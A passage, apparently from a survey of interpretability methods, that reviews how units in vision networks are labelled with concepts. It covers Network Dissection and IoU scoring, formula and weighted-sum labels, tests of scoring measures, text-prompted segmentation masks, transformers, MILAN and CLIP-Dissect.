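| Third range | Formula | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| Second range | Formula | 0.15 | 0.49 | 0.18 |
| Lowest range | Formula | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.34 |

With a single-concept label, as in 2017, an average of 86 per cent of the mask lay outside the named concept. This average seems to include units that would fail the 0.04 cut-off, so accepted labels may fit better. Formulas raised the IoU from 0.05 to 0.08 but left activation coverage almost unchanged, so they accounted for little more of the area where the units were most active.

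### Default labels in the low ranges

The lowest range has by far the best scores in the table, but its labels are nearly worthless. Most are unions of common colours, such as "black OR blue OR grey", and the same few recur for many units. La Rosa and colleagues got labels of this kind in every range when they ran the method on untrained networks. They call these default labels, meaning the labels the search returns when activations are random.

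In the trained ResNet-18, 93 per cent of 128 units had a default label in the lowest activation range, 37 per cent in the second and 1 per cent in the third. None had one in the two highest ranges. In a DenseNet layer without ReLU, where activations can be negative, default labels peaked in the middle range, at 95 per cent, and were rare at both ends. In both networks, default labels were most common for activations close to zero.

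Chance alone could produce the high IoU. Suppose a label covers 54 per cent of the pixels and an unrelated mask covers 34 per cent. They overlap on 0.54 × 0.34 = 0.18 of the pixels and together cover 0.70, which gives an IoU of 0.26, more than six times the 2017 cut-off. The 2017 masks were much smaller, so chance scores stayed far below the cut-off.

Activation ranges further from zero had more informative labels. In networks with ReLU, lower activations often matched general concepts such as buildings or sky, and higher ones matched more specific objects. The weaker responses tended to surround the object that the strongest ones marked. Unit 455, for example, responded to streets in increasingly specific settings as its activation rose. Other units matched unrelated concepts in different ranges, such as unit 368, which had labels for windmills, closets and amusement parks.

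La Rosa and colleagues inspected the 128 units by hand and judged that about 15 per cent responded to related concepts in every range. They counted the other 85 per cent as polysemantic, compared with the 31 per cent that Mu and Andreas had found among the highest activations. La Rosa and colleagues warn that these judgements are subjective. With five formulas per unit, an unrelated concept is also more likely to appear by chance. Even so, labels drawn from the highest activations probably describe only a minority of units at all activation levels.

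### Labels as weighted sums

Five formulas can contain 15 concepts, and Oikarinen and Weng consider this too hard to understand. Their Linear Explanations describe a unit by a weighted sum instead:

s(x) = w₁P(c₁|x) + w₂P(c₂|x) + …

P(c|x) is the probability that concept c appears in image x, and s(x) is the predicted activation. The label "3 × snow + 1 × dog" predicts an activation of about 3 for an empty ski slope, 1 for a dog indoors and 4 for a dog in the snow, whereas the formula "snow OR dog" would treat all three images alike.

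The probabilities come from existing image labels or from SigLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image. A regression then finds weights that predict the unit's average activation on each image, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. The program then builds a shorter label by adding one concept at a time from the most promising candidates. It stops at ten concepts, or when no candidate would raise the correlation between predicted and real activations by more than 0.02 on separate images. Labels for the last stage of the ResNet-50 averaged between four and five concepts.

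This method covers the whole range of activations but drops the comparison of positions that distinguished Network Dissection. Both the probabilities and the activations are for whole images, so a unit that fired on the grass beneath every cow could get the label "cow". Oikarinen and Weng note that the same regression could use pixel labels, though this would take more computation.

### Comparing predicted and real activations

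A good label should let someone predict how strongly a unit will respond to a new image. Oikarinen and Weng tested this by using a second, larger SigLIP model to estimate which concepts were in images held back from the fitting. They predicted activations from these estimates and correlated them with the real ones. For Network Dissection, the predicted activation was the probability of the one named concept.

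| Method | ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | ResNet-18 trained on Places365 |
|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Weighted sum, from image labels | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| Weighted sum, from SigLIP | 0.38 | 0.44 |

The square of a correlation is the share of the variation that a straight-line prediction can explain. That share is about 2 and 4 per cent for the Network Dissection labels, and 14 and 19 per cent for the best weighted sums. In the first stage of the ResNet-50, the correlation for Network Dissection was only 0.03.

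The comparison gives weighted sums an advantage, because Oikarinen and Weng fitted them to the quantity being scored and let them combine several concepts. Network Dissection chose its labels to match positions in a map, which this test does not measure. The weighted sums also benefited from the use of related models to write and test the labels. With a simulator from a different family, the ResNet-50 correlations were 0.30 for SigLIP's weighted sums and 0.10 for Network Dissection, so most of the gap remained.

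A harder test replaced the unit's real activations with the predicted ones and measured how much the network's loss changed on each image. A score of 1 means no change, and 0 means the predictions did no better than substituting the unit's average activation. Network Dissection scored 0.017 and the best weighted sums 0.073. Oikarinen and Weng suspect that much of the remaining difficulty comes from the units themselves, which may have no simple description. Network Dissection's low score means that a unit's 2017 label is very little help in working out what the unit contributes to a typical prediction.

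### Testing the scores themselves

All of these comparisons depend on the measure used to score a label. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) puts 18 such measures into a common form, in which each takes a list of the unit's activations and a list showing where the concept is present, and returns one number. The paper illustrates the problem with six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The unit in the example fires only on the three pets.

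| Label | Share of active images that show the concept | Share of the concept's images that activate the unit | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For a unit that detects pets, the share of its active images that show the concept can't distinguish "pet" from the overly broad "animal", and the share of the concept's images that activate the unit can't distinguish "pet" from the overly narrow "dog". Oikarinen and colleagues call the first measure recall and the second precision, although some earlier papers swap the names.

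They turned the example into two sanity checks. One deletes half of a concept's labels at random, which makes the concept too narrow, and the other doubles the number of labels by adding random ones, which makes it too broad. A sound measure should score the concept lower after either change. They ran both checks on vision and language networks in eight settings and required the score to fall for more than 90 per cent of units on average.

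| Measure | Score fell after deleting labels | Score fell after adding labels |
|---|---|---|
| IoU | 93.6% of units | 99.8% |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |

Only five measures passed: IoU, correlation, cosine similarity, the F1-score and the area under the precision-recall curve. The F1-score equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so it ranks labels in the same order as IoU.

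This supports the measure that Bau and colleagues chose in 2017, but not their check of the results with human raters. Because the raters judged only each unit's top images, they in effect measured recall. They could have accepted "animal" for a unit that responds only to dogs, so some accepted labels may have been too broad.

The evidence for IoU is also limited. Oikarinen and colleagues used labels for whole images or words, not pixels. For units in hidden layers, they took the concept with the highest IoU as the correct one, which makes the test easier for IoU to pass.

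Mask size also matters. Let b be the number of pixels where the unit is active but the concept is absent, and d the number where both are absent. Oikarinen and colleagues show that random extra labels raise the IoU whenever b/d is greater than the IoU. With a mask that covers 0.5 per cent of the pixels, b/d is usually about 0.005 or less, so random extra labels do not raise an IoU that is above the 0.04 cut-off. With an unrelated mask that covers 34 per cent, b/d is 0.34/0.66, or about 0.5, and random extra labels always raise the IoU. This is probably why the search in the lowest range ends with unions of common colours.

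Small masks have the opposite weakness for large concepts. Suppose the mask covers 5,000 of a million pixels, a colour covers 90,000, and they share 4,000. The IoU is 4,000/91,000 = 0.044. Deleting half of the colour's labels at random gives 2,000/48,000 = 0.042, so the score barely changes when half of the concept is missing.

Oikarinen and colleagues also tested the measures on units whose function they already knew, mainly output units trained to recognise one class. They scored each measure on how reliably it ranked correct labels above wrong ones, with 1 being perfect. Correlation did best on average at 0.88, followed by IoU at 0.81 and recall at 0.67. IoU probably scored lower than correlation because it reduces activations to on or off. Its threshold was also tuned for each setting, so a fixed 0.5 per cent might do worse. Output units may differ from hidden ones, but the result gives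 some reason to prefer correlation when the strength of the response matters.

### Do pictures of the label activate the unit?

In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) check each unit's label against new images created for the test, as Kopf and colleagues did in *CoSy*. Their method first selects units whose 99th-percentile activation is more than ten times the median, which leaves out units with no clear preference. It then groups the parts of the images that activate each unit most and uses an image-text model to propose concepts for each group.

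A concept is verified using pictures of it made by an image generator. The activation rate is the share of these pictures that activate the unit more strongly than 99 per cent of the real photographs do. For unit 162 of a ResNet-18, the rate was 0.98 for "curly dense coat" but only 0.26 for "small round beards", although both concepts came from the unit's top images.

In the layer before the output of a ResNet-50, Network Dissection's labels had an average activation rate of 45 per cent, and the new method's labels had 86 per cent. If generated pictures behave like photographs, an unrelated label would score about 1 per cent, so the older labels are clearly informative. But more than half of the pictures generated from them did not strongly activate the unit. Ji and colleagues give only an average, which does not show whether labels with a higher IoU did better.

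The 86 per cent rate is partly due to the method's design, which discards labels with below-average activation rates and then recalculates the average. Without this verification step, the rate was 73 per cent. That is still well above 45 per cent, but selecting units with a clear preference also raised it.

A high activation rate also doesn't show that a label is complete. It measures how often the concept activates the unit, which is precision in Oikarinen and colleagues' terms, and precision fails their test for labels that are too narrow. If a unit responds to all pets, for example, pictures of dogs would fully confirm the label "dog". The 2017 raters could miss the opposite error, a label that is too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore suggest combining human judgments of the images that activate a unit with newly generated images of the label.

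## Adding new concepts: from annotated lists to masks made from text

Network Dissection and the formula searches take a unit's label from a list of concepts that already have masks. If the right concept is missing, the unit gets no label or the wrong one. Zhou and colleagues give "the corner of a room" as an example of a concept that Broden lacks, partly because it is hard to name.

A unit can also fail to count as a detector because the list has only a broader concept than the one it responds to. Suppose that legs make up a tenth of the pixels labelled "chair", and that a fifth of those leg pixels belong to wooden stools. A unit that outlined the legs of wooden stools perfectly would have an IoU of 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 with "chair", half the required 0.04.

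Formulas cannot supply concepts missing from the list, since they only recombine those already on it. This is why the unit for vertical rails was labelled "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". Mu and Andreas mention missing concepts as one possible reason their formulas left much of the units' behaviour unexplained.

### The cost of one more concept

To add "vertical rails" to Broden, annotators would have to check every image used to score the concept, since unmarked rails would lower a rail unit's score. If they marked only half of the rails, even a perfect rail unit would score 0.5. That is far above the cut-off, but a unit gets the name of its highest-scoring concept, so partial marking can still produce the wrong name. If they marked one rail in twenty, the perfect unit would score 0.05 for "vertical rails", and a fully marked concept such as "fire escape" could easily score higher.

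At ten seconds per image, checking 60,000 images for a new concept would take 167 hours, not counting the time to outline it. Annotators could instead put the concept in its own category and label fewer images, as Broden does for textures, but the score would then be based on less evidence.

### A new domain: chest X-rays

Broden is unsuitable for a network trained on X-rays, because its photographs show neither lungs nor diseases. In *Towards Semantic Interpretation of Thoracic Disease and COVID-19 Diagnosis Models*, Khakzar, Musatian and colleagues had to use existing annotations from two X-ray datasets. One had bounding boxes for 8 diseases and abnormalities. The other, made from COVID-19 X-rays, had segmentation masks for 14 concepts, including parts of the lungs and medical apparatus. Together they had at most 22 labels, compared with Broden's 1,197.

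Boxes are a poor substitute for masks. A unit that exactly outlined a round patch of pneumonia would have an IoU of only 0.79 with a square box around the patch, and less if the patch were irregular. Khakzar and colleagues also summed each score over only the images that contain the concept. Responding just as strongly in healthy lungs wouldn't lower a unit's score, so their counts of detectors aren't comparable with those from Broden.

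The counts still allow comparisons between networks of the same design. Khakzar and colleagues trained two networks to recognise diseases, one with a loss that gave extra weight to rare diagnoses. The weighted network had 100 concept detectors, compared with 65 in the other. It had three times as many detectors for consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid) and many more for pneumonia. Its diagnoses were no more accurate, which fits the earlier finding that accuracy and the number of detectors can vary independently.

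Other networks were trained only to rate the severity of COVID-19, without labels for the abnormalities present. They too had units that matched consolidation, especially if they had first been trained to diagnose diseases on a larger collection of X-rays. During training, the number of detectors for consolidation and other signs of COVID-19 grew, while the number for less relevant concepts such as "left lung" fell. In the severe cases that Khakzar and colleagues show, a consolidation unit contributed most to the severity score.

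These results suggest that the networks learned medically useful patterns. But because so few abnormalities were labeled, a unit that responded to an unlabeled one could be given the name of a labeled one that often occurs in the same place. Khakzar and colleagues write that more annotations could help identify other important concepts. People who can read X-rays would have to make those annotations.

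### Masks made from a list of words

An open-vocabulary segmentation model can mark concepts that a user describes in text, even if its training data had no masks for them. It builds on networks that convert images and text into lists of numbers, with similar lists for a picture and a phrase that match. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) uses such a model in place of human annotators.

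The user writes a list of concepts and chooses a set of images. The segmentation model, CAT-Seg in the main experiments, then labels each pixel with the concept from the list that fits it best. If the list is "cat", "dog" and "sofa", and a pixel on a cat's back scores 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for them, the pixel joins the mask for "cat". The remaining steps are the same as those La Rosa and colleagues used with human-annotated masks. They divide each unit's activations into five ranges and describe each range with a formula of up to three concepts.

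Each pixel gets only one concept, so if a list includes both "cat" and "animal", the segmentation model has to choose between two correct answers. La Rosa and Gilpin therefore let users divide their concepts into several lists and run the model once for each. A pixel can then be labeled "cat" from one list and "black" from another.

The division also determines which formulas are possible. Two concepts from the same list never share a pixel, so joining them with AND always gives an empty mask. AND NOT is also useless with a single list, so every formula reduces to concepts joined with OR. A label such as "cat AND black" requires two lists.

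Users can change a list after seeing the labels. One unit in a scene network was labeled with "trade name" and its synonyms, with an IoU of 0.093, but its images suggested shops and shop windows. La Rosa and Gilpin added these concepts and made new masks, and the new label included them and had a higher IoU. They argue that such changes are safe because the search won't select an added concept that doesn't match the unit. This is mostly right, but a longer list also makes chance matches more likely, and the new labels were scored on the same images that prompted the change.

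### Do the scores hold up without human masks?

The first test used the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365. La Rosa and Gilpin scored these units on ADE20K's validation images, which have human masks for 150 concepts. They gave CAT-Seg the same 150 names to make a second set of masks. For a third set, they updated the 2020 approach of Bau and colleagues with a newer segmentation network that recognises only the concepts it learned in training. The table gives the mean IoU of the formulas for each range of activations.

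| Activation range | Human masks | Fixed-vocabulary model | Text-prompted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.219 | 0.215 | 0.212 |
| Second | 0.132 | 0.130 | 0.130 |
| Third | 0.102 | 0.106 | 0.105 |
| Fourth | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| Highest | 0.070 | 0.065 | 0.079 |

La Rosa and Gilpin conclude that replacing human masks does not significantly reduce quality. In the highest range, the text-prompted model did better, at 0.079 against 0.070. With 512 units, a gap of this size is unlikely to be due to chance.

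However, each method's scores measure agreement with its own masks, so mistakes that CAT-Seg shares with the scene network can raise the scores, as could happen with the 2020 segmentation network. The table therefore shows that units match machine-made masks about as closely as human ones, but not that the labels are equally correct.

La Rosa and Gilpin repeated the comparison on six other image collections with human-made masks, using 50 units for each. The scores for the highest range are below.

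| Images | Human masks | Fixed-vocabulary model | Text-prompted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADE20K, extended to 847 concepts | 0.098 | 0.071 | 0.103 |
| COCO-Stuff | 0.078 | 0.078 | 0.080 |
| Pascal-Context | 0.077 | 0.077 | 0.079 |
| Mapillary Vistas (streets) | 0.053 | 0.050 | 0.052 |
| Cityscapes (streets) | 0.050 | 0.048 | 0.045 |
| Pascal VOC | 0.077 | 0.084 | 0.051 |

The clear exception is Pascal VOC, where the text-prompted model scored a third lower, probably because the dataset names only 20 kinds of object. Its annotators could leave walls and sky unlabelled, but the model must label every pixel, so its masks for the 20 objects spread into the background. The other measures fit this explanation. The model's masks covered more of the units' active area than human masks did (36 per cent against 25), but the units responded to a smaller share of the masked area (6 per cent against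 11). Four other text-prompted models did about equally badly on these images, scoring between 0.051 and 0.058.

### A bird classifier

The second test was closer to the situation the method was designed for. La Rosa and Gilpin examined 2,048 units of a ResNet-50 trained to identify bird species on CUB, a collection of bird photographs without masks for the concepts they wanted to test. They took the concept names from CUB's annotation categories. The names covered species, colours and shapes of birds, and also parts and their colours, shapes and patterns, such as "blue bird's wing" and "curved bird's bill". They added ADE20K's concepts in case some units responded to water or other backgrounds.

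The wording of the concept names affected the masks; for example, writing "bird's" before the names of parts produced better masks. La Rosa and Gilpin also added "background" and "other" to each list, so that the segmentation model could assign them to pixels that fitted no other name. They excluded both from the labels.

Human masks were available only for other images, so the comparison with these masks used ADE20K. The table shows the results for the highest range of activations.

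| Source of masks | Images | IoU | Share of the unit's active area inside the label | Share of the label's area where the unit is active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-prompted model | Birds | 0.077 | 0.188 | 0.131 |
| Human annotators | ADE20K | 0.052 | 0.144 | 0.100 |
| Fixed-vocabulary model | Birds | 0.029 | 0.674 | 0.033 |

The fixed-vocabulary model could label a bird but not its species or wing, so "bird" appeared in nearly all its labels. Two thirds of the units' active area lay inside these labels, so they were true but far too broad. The IoU was low largely because the labels covered about 20 times as many pixels as the units' masks (0.674 / 0.033), which limits the IoU to about 0.05. The text-prompted labels were only about 1.4 times as large as the masks.

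Using ADE20K's photographs had a different drawback, because some units in the bird network matched objects unrelated to birds. One matched "pool table" with an IoU of 0.328 and another matched "car" with 0.22. La Rosa and Gilpin call these matches hallucinations of the network. But the units may really respond to pool tables and cars, perhaps because the network was trained on other photographs before it was trained on birds. Either way, the labels do little to explain how the network tells one bird from another.

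The text-prompted result also depended on the segmentation model. With the same concepts, five models scored from 0.042 to 0.077 in the highest range. The 0.077 came from CAT-Seg and is the best of five results after tuning. La Rosa and Gilpin had refined the concept lists for CAT-Seg, so the other models might have done better with lists of their own. The lowest score, 0.042, is below the 0.052 from human masks on the wrong photographs.

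### What the raters judged

La Rosa and Gilpin also asked 100 people to rate the labels, and excluded three who had answered suspiciously fast. The raters had experience in AI evaluation tasks but were not specialists in explaining networks. They saw a label and a set of images with only the unit's active regions visible, and rated how many of the label's concepts had a given quality, from 1 (none) to 5 (all). The qualities were alignment (the concept appears in the visible regions), precision (it is neither too broad nor too narrow) and relevance (it would help with the network's task).

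| Network and source of masks | Alignment | Precision | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes, text-prompted model | 3.53 | 3.19 | 3.34 |
| Scenes, human annotators | 3.53 | 2.98 | 3.13 |
| Scenes, fixed-vocabulary model | 3.10 | 2.60 | 3.25 |
| Birds, text-prompted model | 3.32 | 3.27 | 4.30 |
| Birds, human annotators (ADE20K images) | 3.17 | 3.08 | 1.51 |
| Birds, fixed-vocabulary model | 3.83 | 3.22 | 2.59 |

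The large differences are in relevance for the bird network, where the text-prompted labels scored 4.30, compared with 1.51 for human masks and 2.59 for the fixed vocabulary. But most concepts in the text-prompted lists were about birds, so a label picked from them at random would probably seem relevant to identifying birds, even if it had nothing to do with the unit.

Alignment is the better test of whether a label is correct, and the fixed-vocabulary model scored highest on it for birds. La Rosa and Gilpin explain that the model's label was often just "bird". Raters could only accept or reject that label as a whole, and few rejected it for a picture of a bird's head. On the scene network, the text-prompted labels did as well as those from human masks.

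The study also tested few units, even though it had 100 raters. It asked 60 questions per network, each about a different unit, and split them across three sources of masks and three qualities. Each average in the table therefore covers only about seven units, and the averages being compared come from different units. This is enough to show that "pool table" is an odd label in a bird classifier, but not to settle the smaller differences.

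### When the two kinds of mask disagree

The scene test had both human and machine-made masks, so La Rosa and Gilpin could compare the labels that each produced. The two sets of labels shared 86, 91, 82, 70 and 56 per cent of their concepts, from the lowest range of activations to the highest. Agreement is best in the low ranges, where labels carry the least information, and worst in the highest range, which matters most for naming a unit.

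Some of the disagreement is minor. In one case, human masks led to the label "CD player" and machine-made masks to "video player", probably for the same kind of object. La Rosa and Gilpin used the word database WordNet to merge concepts that shared a meaningful broader term, which reduced the 150 concepts to 101. This reconciled only 4 per cent of the concepts in the labels. Another 8 per cent, such as "mountain" and "hill", differed but appeared together in more than three quarters of the relevant images.

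A further 17 per cent appeared together in more than half of the images, and 19 per cent did so less often or never. La Rosa and Gilpin attribute many of these cases to gaps in the concept list. Some units seemed to respond to a visual pattern that the list did not name, so each search returned a different object that happened to show the pattern. In such cases neither label is right, and human-made masks are no more reliable than machine-made ones.

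The segmentation model also made obvious mistakes, such as often labelling upright tanks as arcade machines. La Rosa and Gilpin say users can easily spot such errors by looking at the images. That is true for one unit, but checking every label by eye would bring back much of the manual work the method was meant to avoid.

### Why some concepts remain hard to mark

Entering "vertical rails" as a prompt for a text-prompted model would take seconds, but the model might not mark the rails correctly. La Rosa and Gilpin report that most of the models they examined had been trained on prompts with fixed wording such as "a photo of a …", which suits trees and sofas better than patterns. When they tried wording better suited to their purpose, both the masks and the labels got worse. The method therefore makes new objects easy to add, but helps much less with textures and arrangements of lines.

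Adding a concept can also change the masks of other concepts. If "shop window" is added to a list, it takes pixels from "window" and "building", and it can affect uncertain pixels elsewhere. La Rosa and Gilpin saw little effect on the labels, except for the concepts that formulas excluded with AND NOT, but they warn that larger changes to a list could have a greater effect.

Memory also limits how many concepts a user can test at once, because the segmentation models store a score for every concept at every pixel. For one image of 512 × 512 pixels and a list of 10,000 words, that is about 2.6 billion scores, or about 10 gigabytes at four bytes each.

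### Newer segmentation models

A newer kind of model could remove some of these limits. *SAM 3* (2025) introduces a model from Meta that takes a short noun phrase, such as "yellow school bus", and marks every matching object in an image. Its training data had 4 million different concept labels, including hard negatives, which are plausible phrases for things not in the image. The model is about twice as accurate at this task as earlier systems.

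SAM 3 handles each phrase separately. According to *CoCo-SAM3* (2026), it outputs a mask for the phrase and a score for whether the concept is present. The mask for an absent concept can therefore be empty, so a short list of concepts would not force the model to label a wall as a sofa. Masks for "cat" and "animal" can also overlap, which formulas that combine concepts with AND require.

Longer concept lists would take more time rather than more memory. For each image, *Training-Free Generalized Few-Shot Segmentation through Open-Vocabulary Semantic Arbitration* (2026) runs the main part of SAM 3 once and a much smaller part once per concept. Covering all of Broden's concepts and images would take about 72 million runs of the smaller part.

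No published study seems to have labeled units with SAM 3 yet, and anyone who tried would have to decide when a concept counts as present. The few-shot paper keeps objects whose combined score is at least 0.20. *Open-Ended CT Volume Segmentation with Weak Supervision from Language* (2026), which applies SAM 3 to medical scans, requires a probability of at least 0.5 both for the concept and for each object. A lower threshold produces larger masks and more false ones, so the choice would affect every unit's IoU.

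The wording of prompts still matters. In the few-shot experiments, SAM 3 worked only when the prompt was the class name alone. With "a photo of a" before the name, it marked nothing in any test image. Specialist terms are a bigger obstacle. *Revisiting foundation models for cell instance segmentation* (2026) found that SAM 3 did not recognise "nucleus" in microscope images, and that words for shapes, such as "blob", often worked much better than "cell". A general model may therefore be least able to replace human masks in the fields where they are scarcest, such as that of the X-ray study.

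### Someone must still think of the concept

Text prompts remove most of the work of drawing masks, but the search still returns only concepts that someone has listed. The lists in both main tests came from people who had annotated the same images, so the lists suited those images unusually well. A researcher with a new collection of images would have to write a list from scratch.

*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a language model to propose a concept for a unit, creates pictures of that concept with an image generator, and refines the proposal based on the unit's response. On average, 25 per cent of the concepts it found were missing from predefined vocabularies. The search can go beyond what a researcher would think to list, but it tests whole pictures rather than regions within them.

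Another option is to look for structure first and name it later. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activations as a set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. In ecological photographs, some of these features matched parts of animals' bodies, although the method used no masks or part labels. *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (2026) calculates an IoU without named concepts by comparing features with clusters used in place of human labels. A high score means that a feature is active mostly within one cluster, but a person or another model still has to work out what the cluster shows.

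## Other architectures and labelling without masks, 2020 to 2026

Masks made from text let researchers test new concepts, but Network Dissection also needs a mask for the unit, which it makes by enlarging the unit's activation map to the size of the image. The method works only if the unit produces a two-dimensional map, a high value at one position reflects what is at the matching place in the image, and a high activation means the unit's concept is present. Convolutional layers with ReLU mostly meet these conditions, but fully connected layers and transformers often do not, so researchers had to adapt the method or label their units without masks.

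### Units without a map

A unit in a fully connected layer produces a single number for the whole image. One can treat this number as a map with one position, but the mask then covers either the entire image or none of it.

In *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*, Bykov, Kopf and colleagues (2023) tested Network Dissection on the output units of five networks. The correct name of each unit is known because training assigns it a class. Two of the networks perform segmentation, so their output units have maps, and Network Dissection named 95 per cent of these units correctly. The other three classify whole ImageNet photographs. For these, they used bounding boxes as masks, and Network Dissection named only 19 to 20 per cent of the units correctly.

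The threshold may explain part of the failure. Each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes makes up 0.1 per cent of the validation images, but the usual threshold keeps the top 0.5 per cent of activations. Even a perfect goldfish unit would therefore have a mask covering five times as many images as the goldfish class contains. A similar class with larger objects could then get a higher IoU and become the unit's label.

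### Vision transformers

A vision transformer (ViT) cuts an image into square patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers called a token. ViT-B/16, a common version, uses patches of 16 × 16 pixels, so a 224 × 224 image gives 14 × 14 = 196 patch tokens with 768 numbers each. Taking the number at the same position in every patch token gives a 14 × 14 grid, the same size as the maps in VGG-16's last convolutional layers. One could enlarge this grid and score it against masks in the usual way.

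Grid positions are less reliable, though. In a step called attention, each token receives a weighted mixture of information from all the tokens, with weights that depend on the image. The effective receptive field of a convolutional unit is concentrated around its own position, but a ViT token can receive information from the opposite corner of the image even in the first layer. A high value on a patch of sky may therefore reflect a bird elsewhere in the image.

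Many ViTs also have a class token, which doesn't correspond to any image patch. It collects information from the other tokens, and the network's prediction often depends on it alone. In that case, the last-layer values used for the prediction have no location in the image.

Single units may also be the wrong thing to label. Each layer of a transformer adds its results to a running total for every token, and no function like ReLU acts separately on each number in that total. Godfrey and colleagues had found few interpretable units in convolutional networks without a ReLU at the corresponding point. A unit's value can also be negative and still support a class. For example, a unit with a value of −3 and a weight of −2 for "dog" adds 6 to the score for "dog". A mask made from the unit's highest values would miss such values. In *MICLIP*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) make a similar objection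 to Network Dissection and most of its successors.

Mask-based labelling of transformer units appears to be rare, but Shi and colleagues included Network Dissection as a baseline for two transformers and a ResNet-50. Their own method, MICLIP, uses OpenAI's CLIP, which represents matching images and texts as similar lists of numbers. MICLIP learns to convert a layer's activations into a list of the same kind, close to CLIP's lists for both the input image and the name of the class the network predicts.

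For each ImageNet class, Shi and colleagues took the five units that each method ranked as most relevant and set them to zero. They then repeated the test with five features from a sparse autoencoder, which represents the same activations along new directions. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Network | Network Dissection, units | Network Dissection, features | MICLIP, units | MICLIP, features |
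|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | −2.95 | −0.08 | −17.24 | −10.99 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.37 | −4.03 | −0.04 | −32.04 |
| CLIP's ViT-B/16 | −0.88 | −1.99 | −1.50 | −17.70 |

With both methods, removing units did more damage than removing features in the ResNet, and less in the two transformers. Two of the three other methods that Shi and colleagues tested gave the same pattern, as one would expect if concepts line up with units in the ResNet but not in the transformers. The third, a simple baseline that chose units and features by their activation values, gave the opposite result in the ResNet, where removing features did more damage (11.98 points against 8.98), and in CLIP's transformer, where removing units did more (23.30 against 15.94). The pattern therefore depends partly on how the units are chosen. Removing a feature may also change the activations more than removing a unit does, which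 could explain some of the gap in the transformers. It would not explain why removing units did more damage in the ResNet with four of the five methods.

The low figures for Network Dissection are harder to interpret because Shi and colleagues probably used an adapted version. They ran it on ImageNet photographs, which have class labels but generally no segmentation masks.

Formula labels have the same restriction. La Rosa and Gilpin define their optimal search on the activation maps of convolutional layers and leave transformers to future work. One network they tested, EfficientViT, combines attention with convolutions but keeps two-dimensional maps.

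*Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts* (Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues, 2026) cites three studies from 2025 on diffusion models, which generate an image by gradually removing noise. Researchers trained sparse autoencoders on these models, then changed the features to see how the generated images changed. This is closer to the insertion tests in *GAN Dissection* than to a comparison with masks.

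### MILAN: describing the active regions

MILAN was an early attempt to label units without a list of concepts. Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues designed it to describe units in free text, such as "the top boundaries of horizontal objects" (*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, 2022).

It starts with the 15 images that activate a unit most and keeps only the regions where the activation is in the unit's top 1 per cent. A captioning network then estimates P(d | E), the probability that a person would describe this set of regions, E, with the words d. A second network estimates P(d), the probability that a person would use those words for any unit at all. MILAN chooses the description with the highest value of

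log P(d | E) − 0.2 log P(d)

The second term favours specific descriptions. Suppose "animals" has a probability of 0.02 for these regions and 0.01 in general, while "grass near animals" has probabilities of 0.01 and 0.00001. "Animals" scores −3.9 + 0.9 = −3.0 and "grass near animals" scores −4.6 + 2.3 = −2.3, so MILAN returns "grass near animals" even though people would be less likely to say it.

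To train the two networks, Hernandez and colleagues collected about 60,000 human descriptions, three for each of 20,000 units in seven networks. One of the seven, the vision transformer DINO, supplied 1,200 fully connected units. Once trained, MILAN can describe units in other networks without further human work.

To test MILAN, they held back one network at a time and compared each method's labels with people's descriptions using BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning. Across four convolutional networks, MILAN scored 0.31 to 0.38, Network Dissection with masks from segmentation networks scored 0.21 to 0.25, and Mu and Andreas's formulas scored 0.01 to 0.03. The formulas probably scored so low because people don't describe pictures with logical expressions such as "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape".

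The measure favours MILAN because MILAN had learned to write in the style of the human descriptions it was compared with. On three of the four networks, MILAN kept most of its lead over Network Dissection when the researchers dropped the second term and used the captioning network alone. Other captioning methods trained on the same descriptions do at least as well. *DeViL* (2023) reports average BERTScores of 0.382 for its own method, 0.381 for ClipCap, a general captioning method, and 0.362 for MILAN.

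MILAN carried over to DINO, a transformer. After training only on convolutional units, it scored 0.34 on DINO's units, about the same as when it was trained on one convolutional network and tested on another. It still made errors on unfamiliar subjects, such as describing a unit whose images included brass instruments as "noodle dishes".

In a stronger test, Hernandez and colleagues used MILAN's descriptions to repair a network. They trained a ResNet-18 on ten classes of photograph, with the correct class name written in the corner of half the images. When they tested it on photographs with random, mostly wrong, names, accuracy was 58.8 per cent, compared with 69.9 per cent without the misleading text. MILAN's descriptions mentioned text, words or letters for 300 of the 1,024 units examined, and removing 13 of these raised accuracy by 4.9 points. Removing units without regard to their descriptions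 raised it by less than one point. The descriptions therefore identified units that caused some of the errors. The gain fell to 3.1 points when the researchers chose how many units to remove without looking at the misleading photographs.

### CLIP-Dissect: comparing images with words

MILAN needed thousands of human descriptions before it could label anything. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) avoided this by using CLIP, which had already learned to match images with text.

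CLIP-Dissect labels a unit using any collection of images and any list of words, usually the 20,000 most common in English. The list is a text file, so users can add a concept by adding a word. The method uses CLIP to score how well each word fits each image, then records the unit's average activation on each image and chooses the word whose scores best match these activations.

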